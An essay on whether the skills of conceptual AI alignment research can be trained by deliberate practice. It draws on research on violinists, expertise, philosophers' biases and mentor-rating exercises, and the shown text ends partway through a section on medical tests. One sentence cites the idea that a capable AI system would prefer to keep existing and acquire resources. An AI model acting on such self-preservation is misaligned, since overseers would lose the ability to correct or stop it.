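# Whether Conceptual Alignment Skills Can Be Trained by Deliberate Practice

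## What are deliberate practice and conceptual alignment research?

Deliberate practice is training in which a qualified teacher sets a student an exercise with a defined goal, and the student attempts it repeatedly, using immediate feedback on each attempt to adjust the next. Psychologists took the idea from the training of classical musicians. AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of the work on it consists of experiments on existing systems. Conceptual alignment research is the part that proceeds mainly by argument, definition and modelling.

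Some alignment researchers want to get better at conceptual work through deliberate practice, but they say that feedback takes a very long time and that the right move is rarely clear in advance and often no clearer afterwards. A violinist hears a wrong note as it is played, while someone who proposes a new account of what it means for a machine to have a goal may wait years to learn whether it was any good, or may never learn. Colleagues can suggest exercises that have answers, such as textbook physics problems, but how much of the research skill these exercises train is an open question.

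### Deliberate, purposeful and naive practice

The term "deliberate practice" comes from a 1993 article by the psychologist Anders Ericsson with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer. In earlier laboratory work, Ericsson had seen a college student improve at a memory task by more than 1,000 per cent over hundreds of hours of practice, and he wanted to know whether anything in ordinary life produced similar gains. The three studied violinists at an international music academy because they reasoned that music teachers have had centuries to find out which exercises work. The best violinists had done more solitary practice during their development than the less accomplished ones.

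Other researchers then applied the term to all sorts of training. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) restated its original meaning in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. They give four criteria, which a violin student learning a new piece can illustrate.

1. She studies individually with a well-qualified teacher, who can judge which aspect of her playing she could improve before the next lesson and who knows techniques that have worked for others.
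2. The teacher conveys a goal that she can hold in her mind. She has to imagine how the passage should sound before she is able to play it that way, which Ericsson and Harwell admit is hard.
3. The teacher gives her an activity that lets her find out immediately how each attempt went.
4. She makes repeated attempts, revising each one, and gradually approaches the sound she has in mind.

The violin student typically has about an hour of lessons a week and works alone the rest of the time. She gets immediate feedback by comparing the sound she has just made with the sound she imagined, and she tries to reduce the difference on her next attempt. At the next lesson, the teacher hears what the week has produced, tells her how far she got towards the goal, and helps her refine her mental picture of the piece so that she notices differences she had been missing. A feedback loop is a cycle of this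 sort, in which an attempt is followed by information about how good it was and then by a changed attempt. The student has a loop that takes seconds inside one that takes a week. Anyone who meets a mentor regularly has something like the weekly loop. The faster loop depends on the student's ear, and a good part of the teacher's job is to train it.

Many people improve through what Ericsson later called purposeful practice, which is individual practice aimed at getting better, with goals and feedback but without a teacher who has extensive knowledge of effective methods. Ericsson and Harwell's examples include chess players who study positions alone from books and databases, and people who train by themselves for darts, bowling or running. Naive practice is just doing the activity, such as playing tennis with friends or doing one's job as its demands come up. By this standard, a researcher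 who writes one paper after another without ever working on a particular weakness is practising naively.

These distinctions have become blurred among conceptual alignment researchers. *Deliberate Practice*, a reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of their research first appears, says people commonly use the term for any practice guided by a theory of the skill, even if the theory is unproven or there is no experienced teacher. Citing a book by Ericsson and Robert Pool, the page warns that purposeful practice can leave a person stuck, because someone who learns bad form may improve for a while but end up with bad habits. It also concludes that deliberate practice in the strict sense needs a highly developed field, because only such a field has experienced teachers. Psychologists still dispute how much of the difference between experts practice explains, partly because definitions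 of practice are loose.

### Conceptual alignment research and deconfusion

The alignment problem arises partly because goals are hard to write down. Taylor et al. (2016) observe that naive attempts to specify an objective formally usually yield a function that rewards behaviour nobody wanted. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, since both help it finish whatever task it has. Researchers who take up these points soon find that words such as "goal", "agent" and "optimise", which seem clear in conversation, are hard to define when a precise claim depends on them.

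The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment theory since before most AI laboratories took an interest, made reducing conceptual confusion its main aim. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update: our new research directions*, called this "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, subtracts infinity from both sides, and seems to have shown that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in much the same way. Soares had escaped this confusion by the age of twenty because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians had worked to develop.

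In his second example, Soares writes that conversations about the risks of AI went in circles around 1998, with people saying things like "we could just unplug it" or that the economy was already superintelligent. Since then, he says, some of them had cleared up enough of the confusion that a newcomer could skip that stage by reading a book. This example is weaker than infinity. Mathematicians agree that Cantor's concepts dissolved the old puzzle, but Soares and his colleagues themselves judged that the conversations about AI had improved, and the objections he lists still have defenders. He also acknowledges that one must rely mostly on abstract argument to discern the deconfusion that MIRI's results are supposed to reflect, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding lets anyone do.

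Soares stresses that deconfusion can be passed from person to person. Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams to convey his intuitions about electromagnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later put them into three lines that anyone with the mathematics could use. But learning a finished concept doesn't teach someone how to produce the next one. At twenty, Soares could think clearly about infinity but, by his own account, was no Cantor. Training in conceptual research would have to teach people to produce new concepts.

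The easiest way to see why that ability gets so little feedback is to compare conceptual alignment research with other kinds of research, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) does in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He asks whether AI systems could take over alignment research. He cares about evaluation because developers can train a system directly on an evaluation signal, and because even without such training, it is far easier to improve when you can tell good work from bad. A human apprentice needs the same signal for the same reasons.

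Carlsmith sorts fields by how people judge the work. Some fields have a single clear metric to improve, such as a language model's accuracy in predicting the next piece of text. In others, like biology and physics, people have to answer vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was run well, how to interpret the results, and what to try next. He thinks people have a strong record of answering these questions, and he credits experiments, which keep producing new evidence, and formal methods like those mathematicians use to check proofs. The record is worse in fields where either is scarce. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain and progress more slowly, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

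In philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people think about a question, argue and come to a view, but no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research. He includes the parts of alignment research that clarify what agency is, describe ways a powerful system could go wrong, or devise safety methods that nobody can yet test. One of his examples is a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge. He does think that thinking and arguing provide some evidence about who is right, but disagreement in these fields is widespread and persistent, including about which existing alignment research is any good.

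A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that Carlsmith had underrated how much ordinary science also depends on conceptual progress. This is a fair point, since a biologist with a muddled concept of a gene will run muddled experiments. But Carlsmith's distinction still holds, because he calls work conceptual to the extent that people have to judge it before any experiment can inform their judgment. Work can therefore become less conceptual as experiments become possible. As AI systems became more capable, researchers were able to test ideas about deception and supervision that had once been pure theory, though the feedback came years too late for a beginner to learn from it.

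Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The claim that the flaws are systematic goes beyond Carlsmith's complaint. A learner could reduce random errors by averaging several judges' opinions, but averaging won't help if the judges err in the same direction, so a learner who improves by their standards may be learning their mistakes.

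### Five parts of the skill

Violinists practise separate skills, and research should be learned the same way, according to Physics Today's *How to become a successful physicist*. It argues that learning by trial and error is inefficient because a research problem offers too many ways to go wrong, and that a good master breaks the craft into subskills, sets progressively harder tasks for each, and gives feedback. Conceptual work divides fairly naturally into five parts, though this division is provisional and is not based on centuries of teaching.

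A researcher has to notice confusion, which means catching the moment when a familiar phrase stops meaning anything definite. She then has to state the question behind the confusion, propose a definition or model that would answer it, and find flaws in the proposal, usually by thinking of a case it gets wrong. She also has to judge which questions are worth pursuing, since there are always more confusions than anyone can pursue. Problem framing means deciding what the question is, which distinctions matter and what would count as an answer. It draws mainly on the skills of stating the question and judging its worth.

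A passage by Soares shows all five within a few paragraphs. He starts with the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo. Nobody fears that either will take over the world, even with implausibly large amounts of computing power, and the intuitive reason is that they reason about a board rather than reality. Some alignment difficulties seem to appear only once a system is "reasoning about the real world". Soares then notices that he cannot say what this phrase means, and he turns his discomfort into the question of what distinguishes a system that reasons about the real world from one that does not.

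He first proposes that the possibilities such a system considers must literally include reality itself. He rejects this because ancient humans reasoned perfectly well about their surroundings without any idea that specific physical equations describe the universe, so the true description of reality was not among the possibilities they considered. He then proposes that the system builds internal models that are, in some sense, little representations of the whole of reality. But a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits is badly wrong and yet seems to count as such a model, while an accurate model of a chessboard does not, and the definition doesn't explain why.

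Soares stops there without an answer. He suspects that the questions are themselves confused, but he thinks the confusion deserves attention because it prevents him from naming part of the alignment problem precisely, and he considers naming a problem precisely half the battle. This judgement about which question deserves the time is the hardest step in the passage for a reader to check. Most readers can tell within a minute or so whether the forest example breaks the definition, but two experienced researchers could easily disagree about whether "what is reasoning about the real world?" was worth a month of work.

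### What a mentor does in a week

Mentors in this field work in different ways, but the usual arrangement resembles a music lesson. A mentee reads and writes for most of the week, shares a draft or some notes, and meets the mentor for perhaps an hour. The mentor asks exactly what the mentee is claiming, objects to a definition, mentions someone who tried the same approach before, and says whether the line of thought seems worth another week. The mentor may also send written comments on the draft between meetings. If the mentee posts the work on a forum, strangers comment and vote on it.

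A mentor's feedback gives the mentee some good information, partly because the mentor can see more than the finished text. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A mentor who hears a mentee think aloud for an hour learns something about that process, such as whether she dropped an objection because she had answered it or because it was awkward. But the feedback comes days after the attempt and is almost all opinion. Experts also disagree, as Carlsmith describes, so a different mentor might have praised the draft that this one told her to abandon.

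Relying on such opinions can also do harm. In *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning* (2023), Raemon (Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong forum's software) recalls that a couple of years after joining the community he felt less able to have good ideas of his own. He blames his habit of asking sharper people what they would do. This is one man's recollection, and he labels it a story. The violin teacher's method guards against this failure because its lessons are meant to make the student a better judge of her own playing. A colleague of Raemon's went further and suggested that people in alignment should spend time in a field such as physics or materials science, where others can tell whether they know what they are talking about. Many replied that they could not spare the months or years.

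Organisations have sometimes dealt with the problem by selecting researchers instead of training them. Soares reports that MIRI for a long time required new researchers to match its existing staff extremely closely in research taste, and relaxed this requirement somewhat only once it thought it understood the field better. MIRI would have had less need for the requirement if it could have reliably taught that taste.

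After the meeting, the mentee has a list of objections and a view about whether to carry on. She revises the definition and looks for a case that breaks the new version. Sometimes she finds one within the hour, so she knows the revision is wrong and can try again. When she finds none, she cannot tell whether the definition is sound or whether she has not yet learned to spot its flaws.

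## Does conceptual alignment work meet the conditions under which practice builds skill?

A mentee who cannot tell whether her definition is sound may still hope that a few hundred attempts will improve her judgement. Whether that hope is justified depends on how strong the evidence for practice is and how closely her attempts resemble the activities psychologists studied.

### The violinists, twice

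Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer asked professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin to nominate violin students who might become international soloists, and ten of the fourteen nominees took part. They added ten good students from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and trained mostly future teachers. The violinists estimated their weekly hours of solo practice for each year since they had started playing. By age 18, the best group had practised for an average of 7,410 hours, the good group for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. The researchers concluded that skill and accumulated practice corresponded completely, and that differences in practice could largely account for differences in performance. They rejected any important role for innate ability, except for height and body size in some sports.

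In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) were surprised by the size of this effect because all thirty violinists were already experts. They also thought the interviews could have inflated it. The original interviewers told the students the purpose of the study beforehand and may have known which group each student belonged to. People who know what a researcher hopes to hear can unintentionally misremember in that direction.

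So they ran the study again at the Cleveland Institute of Music and the neighbouring Case Western Reserve University, with 39 violinists in three groups of thirteen. This time neither the interviewers nor the violinists knew about the groups. The least accomplished violinists had again practised least, about 4,558 hours by the age of 18. But the best had practised less than the good, 8,224 hours against 9,844, a difference that could easily be chance. Practice explained 26 per cent of the variance in performance, compared with 48 per cent in Berlin. (Variance measures how widely people's scores spread out, so this means that about a quarter of the spread in skill went with differences in practice hours.)

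Each group had only thirteen people, and recruiting them took four years. The Cleveland students had also entered far more competitions than the Berlin ones, so they may have been a more select group, in which extra hours of practice matter less. But the Berlin result was less certain than its fame suggests. In 2014 Ericsson published a confidence interval of 2,894 to 11,926 hours for the best group's average, and the good group's average falls well inside it.

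### The dispute over the percentages

Before the replication, Macnamara et al. (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, had pooled studies of practice from every field where they could find them. They screened 9,331 articles and kept 88 studies, covering 11,135 people, that measured both accumulated practice and performance. They counted any structured activity created to improve performance as deliberate practice, and found that on average it explained 12 per cent of the variance in performance. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2018), in *Corrigendum*, corrected the calculations, which raised the average to 14 per cent and moved the figure for each field by a point or two.

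Ericsson and Harwell replied that most of these studies had not measured deliberate practice, and they applied three rules of their own. They kept a result only if it concerned performance that an expert can reliably reproduce, which excluded course grades and coaches' ratings. The practice had to aim at that same performance, so they dropped studies that compared a soloist's practice hours with her ability to sight-read. It also had to be solitary or individually supervised, which excluded team training. Only 14 of the 157 results passed.

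| Field | Variance explained, 2014 | Variance explained, corrected | Results in the 2014 analysis | Results Ericsson and Harwell kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 11 | 5 |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 28 | 3 |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 60 | 5 |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 51 | 1 |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | 7 | 0 |

In the 14 remaining results, practice correlated with performance at 0.54. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, here 29 per cent. Ericsson and Harwell then corrected for measurement error. People misremember how much they practised, and a chess rating or a race time is an imperfect measure of skill, so the correlation between the true quantities should be higher than the one researchers observe. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means that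 a measure has no random error. They assumed 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

0.54 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.78, and 0.78² ≈ 0.61

This calculation gives the figure of 61 per cent, which depends heavily on the reliability of 0.6 assumed for practice estimates. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, pointed out that Ericsson had earlier co-written a paper putting that reliability at 0.8 or above. With 0.8 for both measures, practice explains about 46 per cent of the variance. Ericsson and Harwell had some grounds for assuming a lower reliability, since athletes' estimates of their own hours correlated at only 0.59 with their parents' estimates, and an adult's memory of practising at the age of eight is unlikely to be more accurate. But nobody knows the true reliability, and defensible assumptions can put the share of variance explained by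 practice either above or below half.

Hambrick and colleagues made a more serious complaint, that the standard for what counts as deliberate practice kept changing. In an earlier commentary, Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own. He and Harwell later accepted eight results as deliberate practice, seven of them from studies he had rejected. Even by the new standard, teacher-guided practice correlated with performance at 0.56 and practice without a teacher at 0.51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Macnamara and Maitra found much the same in Cleveland, where teacher-designed practice explained 23 per cent of the variance and all solitary practice explained 26 per cent.

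These last numbers are sobering for mentors, since Ericsson called teacher-guided practice the gold standard, but they don't show that teachers are useless. All the violinists had been taking lessons for years, and chess players who study alone use books written by stronger players. The numbers come from comparing more supervision with less in fields that already know how to train people. Conceptual alignment research has no comparable stock of exercises for a self-taught student to use.

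### Why variance explained does not show whether a skill can be trained

In the bottom row of the table, practice explains about 1 per cent of the variance in professional performance. This does not imply that professionals improve little by practising, so it is not in itself a reason to doubt that researchers can be trained. The high figures for chess and music do not show how much people improve by practising either.

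Suppose that four mentees start at 80, 60, 40 and 20 points on some test of skill, and each gains ten points for every hundred hours of practice. If they practise for 100, 200, 300 and 400 hours respectively, they finish at 90, 80, 70 and 60. The people who practised most have the lowest scores, even though practice caused all of everyone's improvement. If all four had practised for the same number of hours, practice would have explained none of the differences between them. Hambrick and colleagues use similar learning curves to show that training can produce enormous gains within each person whether the correlation between practice and skill across people is positive, zero or negative. A college student in Ericsson's memory experiment went from recalling 7 digits to 79. We don't need to survey how practice varies across people to conclude from this that the skill can be trained.

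A high percentage can also mislead, because when people choose how much to practise, their hours may partly reflect their ability. The psychologist Robert Sternberg made a similar objection in the 1990s, remarking that people give up what they do badly. In a large study of twins, about half of the variation in how much people practised music was associated with genetic differences. A talented child who enjoys the violin because it comes easily will accumulate both hours and skill, and researchers cannot tell from a survey how much of the skill came from the hours.

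Finding out whether a skill responds to training requires training some people, leaving a comparable group alone and testing both. Macnamara et al. excluded such experiments because they were asking how much practice accounts for differences between people. Their figure for professions also rests on seven results from 321 computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers, none of whom did anything like conceptual research.

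In the 2014 analysis, Macnamara and her colleagues also rated how predictable each activity was, meaning how much the situation can change while a person plans and acts, and how many different actions are available. Practice explained 24 per cent of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. This is also a correlation across people, so the problem above applies. But the researchers had predicted the pattern from earlier training experiments, which makes it more credible. The finding is more useful for this question because it suggests looking at the task itself rather than the number of hours.

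### What experience needs in order to teach

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who usually make good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported with some surprise that they mostly agreed.

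Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's account of intuition, in which a situation provides a cue, the cue calls up something in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. For example, an experienced nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit can sense that a baby is developing a serious infection before the blood test comes back positive. When researchers first asked such nurses how they knew, they couldn't say. Through careful interviews about particular cases, the researchers identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature, and turned them into a training programme for new nurses.

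The nurses could learn this because two conditions held. First, the signs really did go with infection. Kahneman and Klein say an environment has high validity when there are stable relationships like this between identifiable cues and later outcomes. Second, the nurses had an adequate opportunity to learn the signs, through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Kahneman and Klein think people with enough talent will eventually become skilled in an environment that offers both. Where validity is close to zero, as they believe it is for the future price of a single share or the state of world politics decades ahead, no amount of experience helps.

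An environment can have high validity even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker players often lose good bets, but better bets reliably win more over many hands, so players can learn to recognise them. For conceptual research, the question is whether the features that make an idea look promising correlate, even loosely, with its turning out to be useful.

Misleading feedback can also be worse than none. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate, from wicked ones, where it misleads. Kahneman and Klein borrow his example of an early twentieth-century hospital physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease, and each confirmation made him more confident.

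Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a person has learned anything. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he understood each candidate and could predict how he would do, and he still felt this way after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Part of the problem is that confidence tends to depend on how coherent the evidence is, whatever its quality. A good conceptual essay is very coherent, so it can inspire confidence even when its evidence is weak.

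In 1992, before Kahneman and Klein, James Shanteau reviewed which occupations produce real experts. He listed livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists and mathematicians among those who perform well, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly despite long experience. He associated good performance with predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, available feedback, tasks that repeat, problems that an expert can break into parts, and objects that stay the same while the expert examines them.

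Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both of Shanteau's groups. Auditors judge accounts receivable well but are much worse at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products, because she finds out within the year, but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced and still feel just as sure. The danger is that she will carry her confidence from the first task to the second, especially as neither she nor her clients can easily see where her skill ends.

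Kahneman and Klein were writing about quick judgements, such as a fire commander's, whereas a conceptual researcher has time to check an argument line by line. But what she reasons about still depends on quick judgements, such as a sense that a distinction makes no difference to the argument or that an objection is worth following up. Practice would have to improve those judgements.

### The five parts of the skill against the conditions

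If expertise is normally fractionated, it makes little sense to ask whether practice can build "conceptual research ability" as a whole, because practice may well improve some of its five parts more than others. The entries below rest on argument, not on measurements of alignment researchers.

| Part of the skill | Do valid cues exist? | Is feedback rapid and unequivocal? | Are there enough similar attempts? |
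|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing confusion | Partly. A phrase that one cannot restate or apply to an example is usually in trouble, but a feeling of understanding is a weak cue. | Half the time. Asking for a definition tests a suspected confusion within minutes, but a confusion that nobody suspects sends no signal. | Yes. Any paper or conversation in the field supplies material. |
| Stating the question | Weakly. A vague question is easy to spot, but two clear questions can look equally good until someone answers one of them. | No. A colleague can say at once whether a question is clear, but learning whether it was the right one may take years. | Some. A researcher can restate one confusion in many ways, but has nothing to score the versions against. |
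| Proposing a definition or model | Partly. A proposal should agree with the clear cases, but one that agrees with all of them may still be useless. | On one side only. A contradiction shows failure at once, and no event shows success. | Yes. A researcher can revise a definition several times in an afternoon. |
| Finding flaws | Mostly. Common faults recur, such as circularity or a case that the proposal forgot. | Yes when someone finds a flaw that others can check. A fruitless search tells her little. | Yes. Published proposals are plentiful, and many have known flaws. |
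| Judging which questions are worth pursuing | Hardly. Elegance or a senior researcher's interest may go with later value, but nobody has established that they do. | No. The outcome arrives late, depends on much besides the choice, and never arrives for questions that people dropped. | No. A researcher makes a few large choices of this kind in a decade. |

Finding flaws comes closest to the nurse's situation because a good objection to a definition is often hard to think of but easy to confirm. Even a beginner can therefore get a clear signal that an attempt succeeded. Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle with the same property, the Remote Associations Test, in which people look for one word that goes with three others, such as "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer, "sky", but everyone who hears it sees that it is right. Failed attempts to find a flaw give weaker feedback.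 Someone who fails to solve the puzzle can look up the answer, but someone who finds no flaw in a new definition has no answer to look up.

It is harder to say whether noticing confusion meets these conditions. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise that a case fits no familiar category as a mark of authentic expertise, and some physicians have it. A researcher seems to need the same ability when a familiar phrase stops making sense. But Kahneman and Klein distinguish detecting that something in the world breaks a pattern from detecting that something is wrong with one's own thinking. Experts can be very good at the first, but there is little sign that people are good at the second. A researcher is therefore in the physician's position when she examines someone else's muddled paper, and in a much worse one when she examines her own. So mentees should probably begin by practising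 on other people's work, though it isn't obvious that the habit will carry over to their own.

Judging which questions are worth pursuing fails every condition in the table, and it may also be wicked in Hogarth's sense. Suppose a respected researcher decides that a question is important. Able people start to work on it, funders notice, and after three years there is a small literature with its own terminology. This seems to confirm his judgement, but his endorsement caused much of it. The questions he dismissed attracted nobody and so produced nothing, which also seems to show he was right. Like the typhoid doctor, he could become very confident this way, and a mentee who learned taste from him would be learning from feedback that his own influence had distorted.

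Conceptual alignment research as a whole therefore doesn't meet the conditions, but some parts come close enough for practice to be worthwhile. How far a mentor's opinion can make up for what is missing depends partly on how much alignment researchers agree with one another, and on whether they agree for good reasons.

### Do philosophers become experts?

Philosophy offers a test of this verdict, because philosophers also propose definitions, look for cases that break them and argue about which questions deserve attention. They have done so for far longer than alignment researchers, with doctoral programmes, experienced teachers and a shared stock of examples. If the lack of feedback is as serious as the table implies, its effects should be visible in philosophers too.

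The question came up because of thought experiments. To test a theory of knowledge, a philosopher describes an imaginary person who has a true belief by luck and asks whether that person knows it. Most philosophers treat the answer as evidence about the theory. From about 2000, "experimental philosophers" began putting such cases to ordinary people, often students, and found that their answers sometimes varied with things that should be irrelevant. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, for example, found that students' willingness to say that a character knew something depended on which other case they had just read. Defenders of the traditional method answered that students are novices, and that trained philosophers read the cases carefully and would not be so easily swayed.

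Weinberg and three co-authors (2010) disputed this answer in *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?* They pointed out that it is an empirical claim, and that research on expertise does not justify assuming it. Shanteau's review showed that in some fields, people who train for years never become better judges than novices. Outsiders are bad at guessing which fields those are. Chess players find out that they have misjudged a position when they lose, but a philosopher who misjudges a thought experiment typically hears only that some colleagues disagree. Philosophers therefore mostly lack the clear and reliable feedback that builds expertise elsewhere.

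Weinberg and his co-authors then considered three things that philosophical expertise might consist of, in case it could grow in some other way: richer concepts, guidance from well-established theories, and practised skill in handling hypothetical cases. They found no good evidence that any of these would protect a philosopher from the particular distortions that the experiments had revealed. Relying on theories raises a further problem, because a verdict that comes from a theory cannot then be independent evidence for it.

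Timothy Williamson (2011), in *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof*, objected that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. The experiments had tested people without philosophical training, so they gave no direct evidence about people with it. Academic training normally makes people better at the tasks it trains. Law students learn to apply general rules to hypothetical cases with attention to the details that matter, and philosophy students learn something very similar. Anyone who thinks philosophy is an exception should therefore produce evidence, and a general lack of evidence for philosophers' expertise is not evidence against it. The defence requires only that philosophers be substantially less prone to error than the students, not that they be infallible.

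Williamson is right that testing students cannot settle how philosophers perform, but his presumption in favour of training is less secure. Clinical psychologists, intelligence analysts and court judges all have demanding training, yet they are on Shanteau's list of experienced professionals who perform poorly, which makes the comparison with law awkward. Physics and mathematics students do become experts, but they can use experiments and proofs to find out when they are wrong. Since training produces expertise in some professions but not others, we have to examine the task itself, and the philosopher's task looks more like the analyst's than the physicist's.

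In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman put pairs of moral scenarios online and compared the responses of roughly 320 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 750 other academics and 1,400 non-academics. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In one familiar kind of pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone either diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person, or stops it by pushing a man into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order in which people read the cases.

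The order of the cases affected all three groups, and it affected the philosophers about as much as the others, though it should make no difference to someone with a settled and reasoned view. People who read about the pushing first were more inclined to rate the two actions alike. At the end, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked for opinions on general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. The order of the earlier cases had also substantially shifted the philosophers' answers to these questions. Some of them seem to have adjusted the principle to fit verdicts that the order had influenced.

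Haste and unfamiliarity with the cases do not seem to explain the philosophers' biased answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested both explanations in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), with roughly 500 philosophers and 900 other academics. They again used trolley cases, along with a well-known problem about a disease outbreak in which people choose differently depending on whether the options mention lives saved or lives lost. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they already knew the problems, had held a stable opinion beforehand, or were experts on the very issue were no less susceptible.

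These are the strongest results in the debate, and Williamson's burden of proof looks well met for this kind of judgement. But the participants were internet volunteers, and trolley cases are unusually contentious, so philosophers might be steadier about knowledge or causation. The experiments also measured consistency rather than accuracy, and trolley cases have no agreed correct answers. Judging cases is also only one part of philosophers' work. Philosophical training could still make people better at spotting an invalid step or an overlooked possibility, where feedback is quicker. The experiments did not test those skills, and one would expect expertise to be fractionated in this way.

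Still, the audit table relies on the judgement that failed. A researcher who proposes a definition of a goal will test it on cases, asking whether a thermostat has a goal, then a bacterium, then a chess program. The table counts agreement with the clear cases as a valid cue. If trained philosophers give different verdicts when the order of the cases changes, the researcher's cases may seem clear partly because of which one she thought of first, and a definition that fits them may just reflect that order. This weakens the entries for proposing definitions and finding flaws, which had looked like the best candidates for practice, at least where a flaw depends on a verdict that reasonable people contest.

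Unlike most defects in conceptual work, inconsistency is easy to detect. A mentee can write down her verdicts on twenty cases, judge them again two weeks later in a different order, and count how many verdicts changed. An old experiment gives some reason to think this is worth doing. Kahneman and Klein describe how Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test scores, built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores, and found that the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models had no information that the clinicians lacked, and only applied each clinician's own policy the same way every time. Goldberg could compare their accuracy because he had an independent diagnosis for each of the 861 patients. The mentee has no such record, so she can learn how often her verdicts change but not which of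 them are right.

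## Can a mentor's grades stand in for a correct answer?

A mentee who wants to know which of her verdicts are right would naturally ask her mentor. He doesn't know the answer either, but he can give her an opinion in a minute, based on more years of experience than she has. A learner who uses a quick opinion like this in place of a slow or missing outcome is relying on proxy feedback.

### Trading accuracy for volume

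Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, described the basic exercise in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). The mentee writes a list of research ideas, and a mentor she respects rates each from 1 to 10. She thinks about the ratings that surprise her, then discusses with the mentor any she still disagrees with. The exercise is meant to improve research taste, by which Olah roughly means the ability to choose good problems. Testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on her taste only a few times a year. A mentor's ratings are less reliable than the results of finished projects, but the mentee can collect orders of magnitude more of them.

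In 2025 Neel Nanda, another researcher in Olah's field, recommended that the mentee also predict the mentor's answer and reasons before asking him anything. When she gets it wrong, she finds out what he noticed that she missed, then restates his argument in her own words until he agrees that she has understood it. Most advice sounds obvious once one has heard it, and predicting beforehand keeps her from pretending that she already knew.

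Neither man reports a trial of his exercise. Olah thinks his taste has improved and that exercises like these helped him and a few people he mentored, but he says he is hardly an expert.

Whether the trade is a good one depends on the kind of errors the mentor makes. Suppose a mentee wants to know how good a certain kind of idea usually is, such as an idea that borrows a concept from economics. She could finish three projects a year, each of which gives a score that is typically off by 1 point in a random direction. Or she could collect 100 of her mentor's ratings, which are typically off by 2 points at random. He may also have a soft spot for economics that adds a constant error to every rating. Averaging *n* scores divides the random error by the square root of *n* but leaves the constant error alone, so the typical error of the average is √(constant² + random² ÷ *n*):

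- three finished projects: √(0² + 1² ÷ 3) ≈ 0.58
- 100 ratings from a mentor with no constant error: √(0² + 2² ÷ 100) = 0.20
- 100 ratings from a mentor who overrates such ideas by 1 point: √(1² + 2² ÷ 100) ≈ 1.02

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The impartial mentor is a much better guide than the projects, while the partial one is much worse, and another thousand ratings from him would hardly help. With these figures, a mentor is a better guide than the projects only if his constant error is below about half a point. The case for Olah's exercise therefore depends on mentors' errors being mostly random, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is true of human judgement of alignment work.

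### Grading without an answer key in medicine

Medical teachers have a similar problem. Doctors often have to decide before they have all the facts, and experienced doctors disagree about how much a new symptom should change a diagnosis. Some teachers therefore use the script concordance test. Each item has a short description of a patient, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information. The student rates from −2 to +2 how strongly the new information counts against or for the option. A panel of experienced doctors has already answered the same items separately, and their answers form the key.

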